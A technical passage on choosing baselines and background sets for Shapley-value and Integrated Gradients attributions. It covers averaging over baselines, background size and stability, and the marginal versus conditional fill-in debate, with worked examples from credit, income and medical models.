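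An analyst can choose between the methods by deciding which condition matters more, but these theorems all take the baseline as given, so they can't be used to choose it. The choice of method may matter little in practice. Higgs and colleagues report that earlier regression studies in the geosciences got almost identical results from Integrated Gradients and Shapley-based methods with the same baseline. But Integrated Gradients needs gradients, which the tree-based models common in credit scoring do not have, so a lender with such a model can use Shapley values but not Integrated Gradients.

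## Averaging over many baselines

Instead of settling on one baseline, an analyst can take a sample of inputs, called a background set, and use each of its rows as the baseline in turn. The value function is then the model's average output when the hidden features take their values from one row after another. With $m$ rows $x'^{(1)}, \dots, x'^{(m)}$,

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\; x'^{(j)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

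This is marginal fill-in, which some authors call interventional. It draws the hidden features from the data without regard to the visible ones, so a masked input may combine a child's age with an adult's weight. Conditional fill-in, described in the next section, is meant to avoid this problem.

Averaging also helps with features that equal their baseline value, which always score zero with a single baseline. In the earlier lending example, the applicant has no record of a repaid loan. If 60% of the background rows have one, masking this feature changes its value in 60% of the comparisons, so it can receive a nonzero score.

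### Two averages of the same kind

Sundararajan and Najmi give the name Random Baseline Shapley to the Shapley value of this averaged game. They define it as the expected single-baseline Shapley value when the baseline $x'$ comes at random from a distribution $D$:

$$\phi_i(x; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(x; x')\bigr].$$

An analyst can average the model's outputs over the background rows and compute one Shapley value, or compute a Shapley value for each row and average those. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that both methods give the same answer. The Shapley value is a weighted sum whose weights do not depend on the baseline, so the averaging can happen before or after the sum.

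The counterpart for Integrated Gradients is Expected Gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. It is an average of single-baseline explanations by definition:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

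The second form gives a way to compute it with fewer gradients. Integrated Gradients with 50 points for each of 100 baselines takes 5,000 gradients. Expected Gradients draws a baseline and a position $\alpha$ on the line together, evaluates one gradient there, and repeats. In the running model, $f(a,b) = 2a + b + ab$ at $(3,2)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ contributes 9 to the score of $a$, and the baseline $(4,1)$ with $\alpha = 0.2$ contributes −3.2.

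A few draws therefore give a noisy estimate. Erion and colleagues computed attributions while training a network so that they could penalise undesirable ones. A single draw per example was enough there because the errors average out over many training steps. When someone explains a single prediction, there are no later steps to average out the errors. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for their attribution maps of digit images.

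Both methods still satisfy completeness, but the average prediction over the background set replaces the baseline prediction. Averaging over baselines also works for other methods that need a baseline. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) calls this expected attribution and also applies it to DeepLIFT.

### Three baselines in the running model

Suppose the background set consists of the three baselines from the previous section, $(0,0)$, $(2,2)$ and $(4,1)$. The model outputs 0, 10 and 13 for these baselines, so the average prediction is 7.67, leaving 6.33 points to explain.

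| Baseline | Total to explain | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 1 | −3.5 | 4.5 |
| Average of the three explanations | 6.33 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Mean input (2, 1) as a single baseline | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The averaged value function gives the same scores. The average output is 10 with only $a$ or only $b$ present. Each of the two therefore adds 2.33 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages to 3.17.

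The two features score differently in all three comparisons, and $a$ ranges from the largest positive score in the table to the only negative one. The averages are correct but hide these differences, so a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the two features matter equally.

The last row shows a common shortcut, which averages the baselines and runs one explanation. It takes a third of the computation here, and in a linear model it gives exactly the right answer, because the average of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ over the baselines is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the average baseline value. In this example it gives 3.5 instead of 3.17, because the product term $ab$ averages 2.67 over the three rows, while the average of $a$ times the average of $b$ is 2.

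*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) gives an example with a larger gap. The model is $(x_1-1)^2 + x_2$, and both features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average prediction is 2, but its prediction at the mean input is 1. Attributions with a mean baseline therefore account for the difference from 1 instead of from 2, and collecting more data does not reduce this error.

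### Drawing hidden features together or separately

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal fill-in so that all hidden features take their values from the same background row. This preserves the dependence among the hidden features but ignores their dependence on the visible ones. Another option is to draw each hidden feature separately from its own column, which ignores both kinds of dependence.

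Whether baselines are drawn as whole rows or one column at a time changes the total to be explained. For the model $x_1x_2$, with the rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally likely, drawing whole rows gives an average prediction of 0.5. Drawing the columns separately makes $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ as likely as the two real rows, which lowers the average prediction to 0.25. The output at $(1,1)$ is 1, so the total to be explained there rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and each feature's score rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

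Merrick and Taly show the same effect with a toy hiring model for a moving company, which accepts only men who lift well. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. For a man who lifts well, sampling baselines as whole rows gives scores of 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. Sampling each column separately creates some women who lift well, though the data has none, and the scores become 0.075 and 0.475.

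In the running example, drawing each feature's baseline value separately gives attributions of 3.5 and 3.5, the same as using the mean input, because it makes the average of $ab$ equal to the product of the averages. Drawing whole rows is the better default because it compares the input with cases that exist in the data, and the starting point is the model's average prediction for those cases.

### Who belongs in the background set

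*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether averaging only replaces the problem of choosing a baseline with that of choosing a distribution. It does, but a distribution is often easier to choose because it can be a group of people or cases that a reader would recognise.

The usual background set is the whole training set or a random sample of it. The attributions then explain why the prediction differs from the model's average prediction. A feature gets little credit if most of the background shares its value. The hiring model requires an applicant to be male just as much as it requires him to lift well, yet being male scores only 0.05 because 90% of the applicants are men. This number would seriously mislead an auditor looking for sex discrimination, and a background set of women would suit the purpose better.

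Merrick and Taly argue that the analyst should start from a question and choose the background to fit it. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare it only with essays that got an A−, the next grade up. They apply this to a model trained on data from the online lender Lending Club. The model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for a high-income borrower, too high for approval.

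| Background set | Average prediction | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts are the main reason in both rows. But three of the other factors contribute only in the second comparison, which matters to a lender who has to state several reasons. They contribute nothing in the first because the borrower differs little on them from applicants in general, many of whom the lender also rejected.

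Restricting the background further, to cases similar to the one being explained, removes irrelevant differences. Sudjianto and Burakov did this in the second comparison of the earlier credit example. But if the background consists of near copies of the applicant, every attribution score is close to zero, which leaves nothing to explain.

Some methods draw each feature evenly from its whole possible range and ignore how common the values are. Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. More than 90% of the people in the data have no capital gains, including the person whose prediction they explained. A value drawn evenly from the range is almost never zero, so nearly every reference had capital gains. The average prediction rose from 0.24 to 0.82, and capital gains received a score of −0.79, mostly because of the sampling, compared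 with −0.03 for a background of real people.

Whoever picks the background set can shift the reported importances without changing the model or the input.

### Weighting rows by closeness to a neutral prediction

As the previous section showed, many inputs can be neutral, and they can give contradictory scores. Hentschel avoids choosing one by averaging over the real observations whose predictions are close to neutral.

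By neutral he means the prediction someone would make without knowing anything about the case. For regression this is the average outcome, which he writes as $f_0$. Izzo and colleagues used the threshold of a decision instead, and the same construction works with that value. Each background row first gets a weight that falls as its prediction moves away from $f_0$:

$$q_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f(x'^{(j)}) - f_0}{\tau}\right)^2\right).$$

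The bandwidth $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls. Hentschel suggests a low percentile of the distances between the predictions and $f_0$, such as the fifth, so that only the rows closest to neutral get much weight. He then adjusts the weights as little as possible to make the weighted average prediction exactly $f_0$, and uses the adjusted weights to average the Integrated Gradients scores.

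Three rows are far too few for this, but they show how it works. Let $f_0$ be 7.67, the average prediction in the running model, and let $\tau$ be 4. The output at $(2,2)$ is 10, the closest of the three to neutral. After the adjustment, the weights are 0.28 for $(0,0)$, 0.57 for $(2,2)$ and 0.15 for $(4,1)$. The weighted scores are 4.28 for $a$ and 2.06 for $b$. They add up to 6.33, as do the equally weighted scores of 3.17 and 3.17, but $a$ and $b$ are no longer tied.

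The equally weighted average is also neutral here, but it combines one prediction far below 7.67 with two above it. Hentschel treats the resulting difference in scores as a bias of Expected Gradients. That is fair only if the goal is to explain, as he wants to, why the model did not make a neutral prediction. If the goal is to compare a case with the population, equal weights are right and Hentschel's weights would be biased.

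The weighting also reduces the number of baselines needed for a stable average, because nearly neutral rows tend to give similar explanations. In his example with the squared term, Expected Gradients needs almost four times as many baselines for the same precision. In a nearly linear model of house prices, however, all the reasonable baselines broadly agreed.

Sometimes hardly any observations are close to neutral. For example, a confident classifier may put almost everyone near 0 or 1 and almost nobody near the average. The analyst then has to accept a wider band of predictions, and Hentschel recommends reporting how far the background's average prediction is from the neutral one.

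### How many rows

Every additional row means more runs of the model, so most analysts use a random sample of the data. The documentation of SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley attributions, suggests 100 to 1,000 rows, according to *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026). In that study, which modelled unwanted background signal in a detector on the Hubble Space Telescope, using more than 250 rows did not make the results more reliable.

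Other studies found 100 rows too few. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a neural network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 background sets and compared the SHAP results. The variance of the scores for age fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. They also ranked the variables by importance, split each ranking into quarters, and measured how much the variables in each quarter overlapped between runs, with 1 meaning they were identical.

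| Background rows | Top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The variables in the middle of the rankings swap places most easily. These rankings combine the explanations of more than 13,000 admissions, so we can infer little from them about how stable one patient's explanation is.

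Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied explanations of single predictions, using 100 background rows. In their most striking case, a model confidently rejected a loan applicant. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. On their larger datasets, of about 45,000 rows, rerunning the explanation generally changed it more than retraining the model did.

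Not all of this comes from the background. The SHAP estimators can also sample subsets of features at random, and Hwang and colleagues could not fully hold that sampling fixed. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which only the background changed. Hentschel drew 1,000 random backgrounds of 100 images each for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The attributions differed by about 10% of their typical size, and two runs shared on average 92% of their ten most important pixels. So the background alone can cause moderate instability even in an easy task, but this test gives no reason to expect a complete change of the top three.

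A fixed number of rows cannot suit every model, because the error depends on how much the single-baseline explanations differ. Merrick and Taly point out that these explanations provide an error estimate at almost no extra cost. If their standard deviation for a feature is $s$ over $m$ randomly drawn rows, a 95% confidence interval for the feature's average score is

$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

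They tried this on a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. With 100 references, the hour of the day had a score of −10 and an interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was unknown. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of references, so halving it takes four times as many, and this tenfold reduction takes about a hundred times as many. It is sensible to start with 100 references and add more until the intervals are narrower than the differences that matter.

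Choosing the rows more carefully can reduce the computation needed. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) select a small subset whose distribution closely matches that of the full data. Across more than 50 datasets, explanations computed with this subset were often as accurate as those from a random sample two to three times its size. Hwang and colleagues later found that this method can make the size of the scores vary less, but that the rankings remained about as unstable as with random sampling.

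Another popular shortcut is to group the data with k-means clustering and use the cluster centres as the background. This produces very stable results, but Hwang and colleagues found that they can differ sharply from the results for the full data. The centres are averages, so they have the same problem as the mean baseline. With a single cluster, the background would be the mean input. In the running model, every rerun would give 3.5 and 3.5, although the average explanation would still be 3.17 and 3.17.

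### Reporting the spread

Using more background rows makes the average more precise, but does not reduce the variation among the individual explanations. In the bicycle example, averaging over the full test set gave the hour of the day a score between 0 and 5, which looks negligible for a prediction of 210. Yet the hour had the largest score of any feature, positive or negative, in more than 60% of the single-reference comparisons. Its contributions cancelled in the average because some references came from busier hours and others from quieter ones.

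Merrick and Taly therefore recommend checking a plot of the single-reference scores, or at least their variance or interquartile range, before relying on the mean. Another simple check is the average absolute score. In the running model it is 5.5 for $a$ and 3.17 for $b$, which breaks the apparent tie.

When the scores fall into distinct groups, a few averages can describe them better than one. Merrick and Taly clustered the explanations for the income model, which had given a well-educated person a surprisingly low chance of earning more than $50,000. Clustering the explanations instead of the background rows ensures that every explanation still comes from a real reference.

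| Share of references | Average prediction | Education | Capital gains | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.70 | −0.12 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| All | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

Education has a small overall average attribution, but it raises the prediction relative to 28% of the references and lowers it by 0.47 relative to another 2%. More than half the references also have low predictions and contribute almost nothing except to pull every average toward zero. To explain why this person's prediction is low, one can drop those references and compare the person only with people who have higher predictions.

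## Filling in hidden inputs from the visible ones

The columns of a real table usually depend on each other, so marginal fill-in can produce combinations that almost never occur, such as a 7-year-old who weighs 90 kg. A fixed baseline has the same problem when its values do not fit the visible ones.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate this by keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and taking the rest from other images, which produces pictures that do not look like any digit. They describe realistic inputs as lying on a data manifold, a thin surface inside the space of all possible inputs. If a few underlying factors, such as a person's age and build, determine many columns in a table, those columns must satisfy constraints that mixing two rows usually breaks.

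Conditional fill-in, which some authors call observational, draws the hidden features from the values they tend to take given the visible ones. Its value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

where $X$ is a random row of the data. If a 7-year-old's weight is hidden, the replacement weights come from other 7-year-olds. With no features visible, $v$ is the average prediction, and with all of them visible it is the prediction itself. The total to explain is therefore the same as with marginal fill-in, but the two methods can divide it very differently.

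### Two features that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show the difference with a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model is $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. For the input $(1,1)$, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the attributions must explain a difference of 0.5.

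| Features visible | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The methods disagree only when $x_2$ alone is visible. Marginal fill-in draws $x_1$ as 0 half the time, which creates the impossible input $(0,1)$. Conditional fill-in always sets $x_1$ to 1, because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$. The Shapley values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are therefore 0.5 and 0 with marginal fill-in, and 0.25 and 0.25 with conditional fill-in. In the conditional case, the first feature revealed determines the output, so the second adds nothing.

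Researchers disagree about whether $x_2$ should get that 0.25, a dispute that began with the definition of SHAP. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland write that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation but estimated it by marginal sampling, assuming the features were independent. Aas and colleagues wanted a better approximation, while Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal version was the right definition. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the shap package mainly computes marginal values, and shapr computes conditional ones.

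### Estimating the hidden values

The conditional definition requires the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones, for every possible set of visible features. An analyst has only a finite table to estimate all these distributions from.

Sundararajan and Najmi use the most direct estimate, which averages the model's output over the training rows that match the input exactly on every visible feature. This works for a few yes/no columns but fails for continuous measurements, which rarely repeat. If no other row shares any of the input's values, making any one feature visible leaves only the input's own row to average. The first feature made visible then gets the whole difference from the average prediction, and the others get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, however the model uses it.

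Even one repeated value can change the attributions a great deal. Suppose the data for the earlier model, $f(a,b) = 2a + b + ab$, consist of the input $(3,2)$ and the rows $(0,0)$, $(2,2)$ and $(4,1)$. The average prediction is 9.25, so the attributions for the input must sum to 4.75. Marginal fill-in gives each feature 2.375. Row matching gives 3.375 to $a$ and 1.375 to $b$, because only the input has $a=3$, but the row $(2,2)$ also has $b=2$. If a more precise instrument had recorded that row as $(2, 2.001)$, both of the input's values would be unique and each feature would get about 2.37.

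Smoothing reduces this sensitivity by also accepting rows that nearly match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations for each visible feature. The scores changed with the tolerance, and they found no clear way to choose it. Aas and colleagues use a gradual version, in which row $j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \exp\left(-\frac{d_j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance between row $j$ and the input on the visible features, adjusted for their spread and correlation. The estimate of $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs when the hidden features come from each row. A smaller bandwidth $\sigma$ makes the estimate more conditional on the visible features: a very large one weights all rows equally, which is marginal fill-in, while a very small one leaves only the nearest rows.

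Another approach is to assume a shape for the distribution. If the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the hidden features $H$ are also normal once the visible ones are known, with mean

$$\mu_{H\mid S} = \mu_H + \Sigma_{HS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S).$$

If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.8, observing a value of 1.5 for one moves the expected value of the other from 0 to 1.2 and reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. Real features are often skewed, so some methods use a copula, which describes the dependence between features separately from each feature's distribution. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (Aas, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) uses vine copulas, which build up the dependence from pairs of features and can follow more complicated patterns.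 *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a copula-based estimator that also supports statistical inference about the importance scores.

For data with many features, Frye and colleagues propose two kinds of neural network. One is a generative model that learns to produce plausible values for any set of hidden features. The analyst runs the explained model on these completed inputs and averages its outputs. The other network takes the data with random features masked and learns to predict the explained model's output directly. This works because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional average, which is $v(S)$. Frye and colleagues found the direct network more stable and accurate, but it works only for the model whose output it learned to predict, whereas a generative model can be used to explain several.

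Two alternatives to stand-in values are training a separate model for every subset of inputs and training one model on data with gaps. Covert and colleagues show that if these models were optimal, their output for a subset would equal the conditional average, as with conditional fill-in. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) divides the estimators of this average into Monte Carlo methods, which sample hidden values, and regression methods, which predict $v(S)$ directly. It uses tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new one.

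All these estimators introduce their own errors. A poorly fitted generative model can again produce unrealistic inputs, and a poorly fitted regression can return a value that the model being explained would never output.

### Setting an input instead of observing it

Janzing and colleagues object to the conditional definition itself, so a better estimator would not satisfy them. They rely on the distinction in causal inference between observing a value and setting it. Learning that a patient is 7 years old changes what a doctor expects the patient to weigh, but typing 7 into a program's age field does not change the weight field.

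They therefore distinguish a person's true features from the inputs of the program. The true features may influence each other in complicated ways, or share a common cause. The inputs affect each other only if someone has programmed them to, and they alone determine the output. To find out what an input does, one sets it and leaves the others as they would have been:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr].$$

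The $do$ marks a value that someone sets rather than observes, and $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is marginal fill-in. The argument concerns only the program, so it does not require knowing how the true features cause each other. It also supports drawing all the hidden inputs from the same row, because setting the visible inputs does not change the dependence among the hidden ones.

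In the small example, $f = x_1$, so changing $x_2$ never changes the output. As a description of the program, the marginal score of 0 for $x_2$ is therefore right, and its conditional score of 0.25 is wrong.

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two definitions on linear models, using simulated normal data and measurements from smartphone sensors. For the smartphone data, they picked four of 561 features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. The marginal scores were closer to the correct attributions, but Janzing and colleagues had defined the correct attribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The experiment therefore shows how far conditional scores can depart from that formula without testing whether the formula is the right standard.

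### Credit for features the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which an unused feature gets a much larger score. The model returns $y^2$ and ignores $x$.

| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | Output $y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| almost ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| almost ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average prediction is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to explain for the input $(5,5)$. Either 5 alone identifies the row, so conditional fill-in divides the 22.5 equally between the two features and gives 11.25 to $x$. If the law forbade lenders to use $x$, a lender who had obeyed the law would appear to have broken it.

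They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. Of the ten available features, the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional fill-in still gave the seven unused features nonzero scores, while a single baseline gave each of them a score of zero.

An input's conditional score can also fall when raising that input increases the output. Suppose a model computes $100x + y$, and the rows $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally common. With $x$ at 1, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 increases the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional score of $y$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9. The score mostly reflects what $y$ implies about $x$. When $y$ is 0, $x$ must be 1, because $y=0$ occurs only in the row $(1,0)$, but when $y$ is 1, $x$ could also be 0.

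They also object that conditional scores do not add up when models are combined. For the input $(5,5)$, they explain the model $y^2$ using only the feature $y$, which gets 22.5, and a second model, $x$, using only the feature $x$. In the combined model $x + y^2$, $y$ gets 13.25 instead of 22.5. This failure comes from changing the list of features between calculations. If both features are on the list every time, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25. The objection still matters in practice, for example when software explains each tree in an ensemble using only the features in that tree and then adds the scores.

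Conditional scores depend on the feature list in real data too. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then explained the model with conditional fill-in, first without and then with body mass index, which the model did not use. Body mass index received credit, and the scores of the other features shrank. An analyst using conditional fill-in therefore has to decide which unused features to include, a choice that does not affect marginal scores.

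### Models that agree on all the real data

Aas and colleagues argue that $v(S)$ should be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in $S$. Someone who knows that a patient is 7 years old, for example, would not guess that the patient weighs 90 kg. Aas and colleagues find that ignoring such dependence between features can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

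Covert and colleagues derive the same definition from the laws of probability. Suppose a model estimates that a 30-year-old's risk of default is 10% with a job and 40% without one. If 5% of 30-year-olds have no job, the risk for a 30-year-old whose employment is unknown is 11.5%. Marginal fill-in would use the unemployment rate among all borrowers. If that rate were 20%, the estimate would be 16%, which is too high for 30-year-olds according to this model and these data. Covert and colleagues prove that conditional fill-in is the only way to extend a model to incomplete inputs that agrees with both the model and the distribution of the data. But the proof treats the value for a subset as a prediction from partial information. Janzing and colleagues reject that premise because they want to know what happens when someone changes an input.

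The strongest objection to marginal fill-in, from Frye and colleagues, is that very different formulas can behave identically on every realistic input. In the small example with two equal features, the only rows that occur are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and all the models below return 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

| Model | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
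| $x_1$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 1.5 and −1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

No amount of this data could determine which formula a training procedure should choose. The marginal scores depend entirely on that arbitrary choice, and formulas with larger weights could make them more extreme without limit.

Someone could exploit this to hide discrimination. If $x_1$ is a person's sex and $x_2$ is a perfect proxy for it, replacing a model that outputs $x_1$ with one that outputs $x_2$ reduces the marginal score for sex to zero without changing any decisions. Frye and colleagues did something similar with a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5%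 of the data, but its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

Sundararajan and Najmi's example of an unused feature and Frye and colleagues' example of a hidden one raise opposite concerns about giving credit to features the model does not use. An auditor checking for discrimination needs both conditional and marginal scores. A nonzero conditional score for sex shows that knowing someone's sex helps to predict the model's output, but not whether the model uses sex, a proxy chosen to stand in for it, or a legitimate feature that happens to differ between men and women. A marginal score of zero, as for the unused $x$, shows that changing the sex field would not change the output, but not that men and women with otherwise typical records receive similar decisions.

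Frye and colleagues also tested the methods on 10,000 simulated data points, each with 20 features, for which the correct explanation was known. In normal points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five were readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation should give those five the highest scores. A detector identified every outlier correctly, but between a quarter and two thirds of its marginal explanations ranked some other feature in the top five, depending on the noise. Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate. Marginal fill-in had combined values from points with a hidden value of 0 and points with a hidden value of 1, which created new outliers to compare the real one with.

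This is good evidence that impossible inputs can spoil an explanation, although an outlier detector is an extreme case because it is designed to detect unusual combinations. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact conditional distributions, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues propose choosing between marginal and conditional fill-in according to the application. Marginal fill-in is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know how a particular program works. A scientist who uses the model only as a tool for studying patterns in the world is better served by conditional fill-in, which is "true to the data". They tested this with one application of each kind.

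The first used a model of loan default trained on data from Lending Club. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their scores, set the top-ranked features to their average values one by one, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much faster when they used the marginal rankings. Some of the features that ranked highly under conditional fill-in had little or no weight in the model, so changing them had little or no effect on the prediction.

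The second case used measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model trained on this data was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. Conditional rankings found more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to genes correlated with the ones the model had picked.

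The loan test favours marginal fill-in almost by construction, because in a model of this kind, setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds of default by exactly its marginal score. Real applicants may also be unable to change one feature alone. For example, paying off a credit card lowers both the balance and the utilisation, so neither feature's score describes the full effect.

The gene test has a clearer standard of success, but a simpler solution did about as well as the conditional scores. Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and explained it with marginal fill-in. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants all the informative genes to get credit can therefore change the model instead of the attribution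 method.

Calling conditional scores "true to the data" is also an overstatement, because they explain the model's outputs and describe the data only as well as the model does. Frye and colleagues show that for an optimal model, $v(S)$ equals the true probability of the outcome given the visible features. They checked this on survey data about drug use, with ten yes/no features, by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched its conditional score in the original model.

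Even then, the scores measure how well a feature predicts an outcome, which may differ from the feature's effect on it. Frye and colleagues describe data in which the sickest patients get the most intensive treatment. Treatment is therefore associated with death, although it slightly lowers the risk among equally sick patients. Averaged over the data, its conditional score is positive because treatment helps to predict who dies, not because it makes death more likely.

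Chen and colleagues' rule works well for deciding what a program does with its inputs, which is the usual question when a loan is refused. For scientific questions, it is safer to describe a conditional score as the information a feature carries about the prediction.

### Compromises

Some methods are designed to keep the causal interpretation of marginal fill-in while avoiding the impossible inputs it can create. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) sets the visible features and draws the others as marginal fill-in does, but averages only over masked inputs that lie in the region of realistic data. Changes to the model outside this region have no effect on the scores.

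In the example with two equal features, the restriction removes $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and gives 0.25 and 0.25, the same as conditional fill-in. Suppose instead that the features are equal only 90% of the time. Marginal fill-in still gives 0.5 and 0, while conditional fill-in gives 0.3 and 0.2. The restricted method gives 0.5 and 0 if the analyst counts the unequal pairs as realistic, and 0.25 and 0.25 if not. This method avoids estimating a distribution for every subset, but the analyst has to decide which inputs are realistic, and that decision can change the unused feature's credit.

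*RelShap* (2026) corrects only for relationships that the analyst knows, such as a column of age bands computed from a column of ages. When the age is visible, the method fills in the matching band. When only the band is visible, the method draws the age from the whole dataset, because the band does not determine the age, so the two can still be inconsistent. For a linear model with two such columns, the method moves exactly half of the derived column's marginal score to the column it was computed from.

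Grouping strongly dependent features avoids the disagreement where it is worst. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the small example count as one feature, that feature gets 0.5 with either method and for every model in the table above. Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the scores of strongly dependent features and reporting the totals. This hides how the credit divides within a group, but the data can't determine that anyway when the features are perfectly dependent.

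### Independent features and computing costs

If the features are independent, the visible ones carry no information about the hidden ones, so marginal and conditional fill-in give the same scores. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) add that a mean baseline also gives these scores if the model is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. The running model meets this condition, so with independent columns that average 2 and 1, conditional fill-in gives the same scores as the mean baseline, 3.5 and 3.5. For a fully linear model with correlated features, the mean baseline still matches marginal fill-in, but generally not conditional fill-in.

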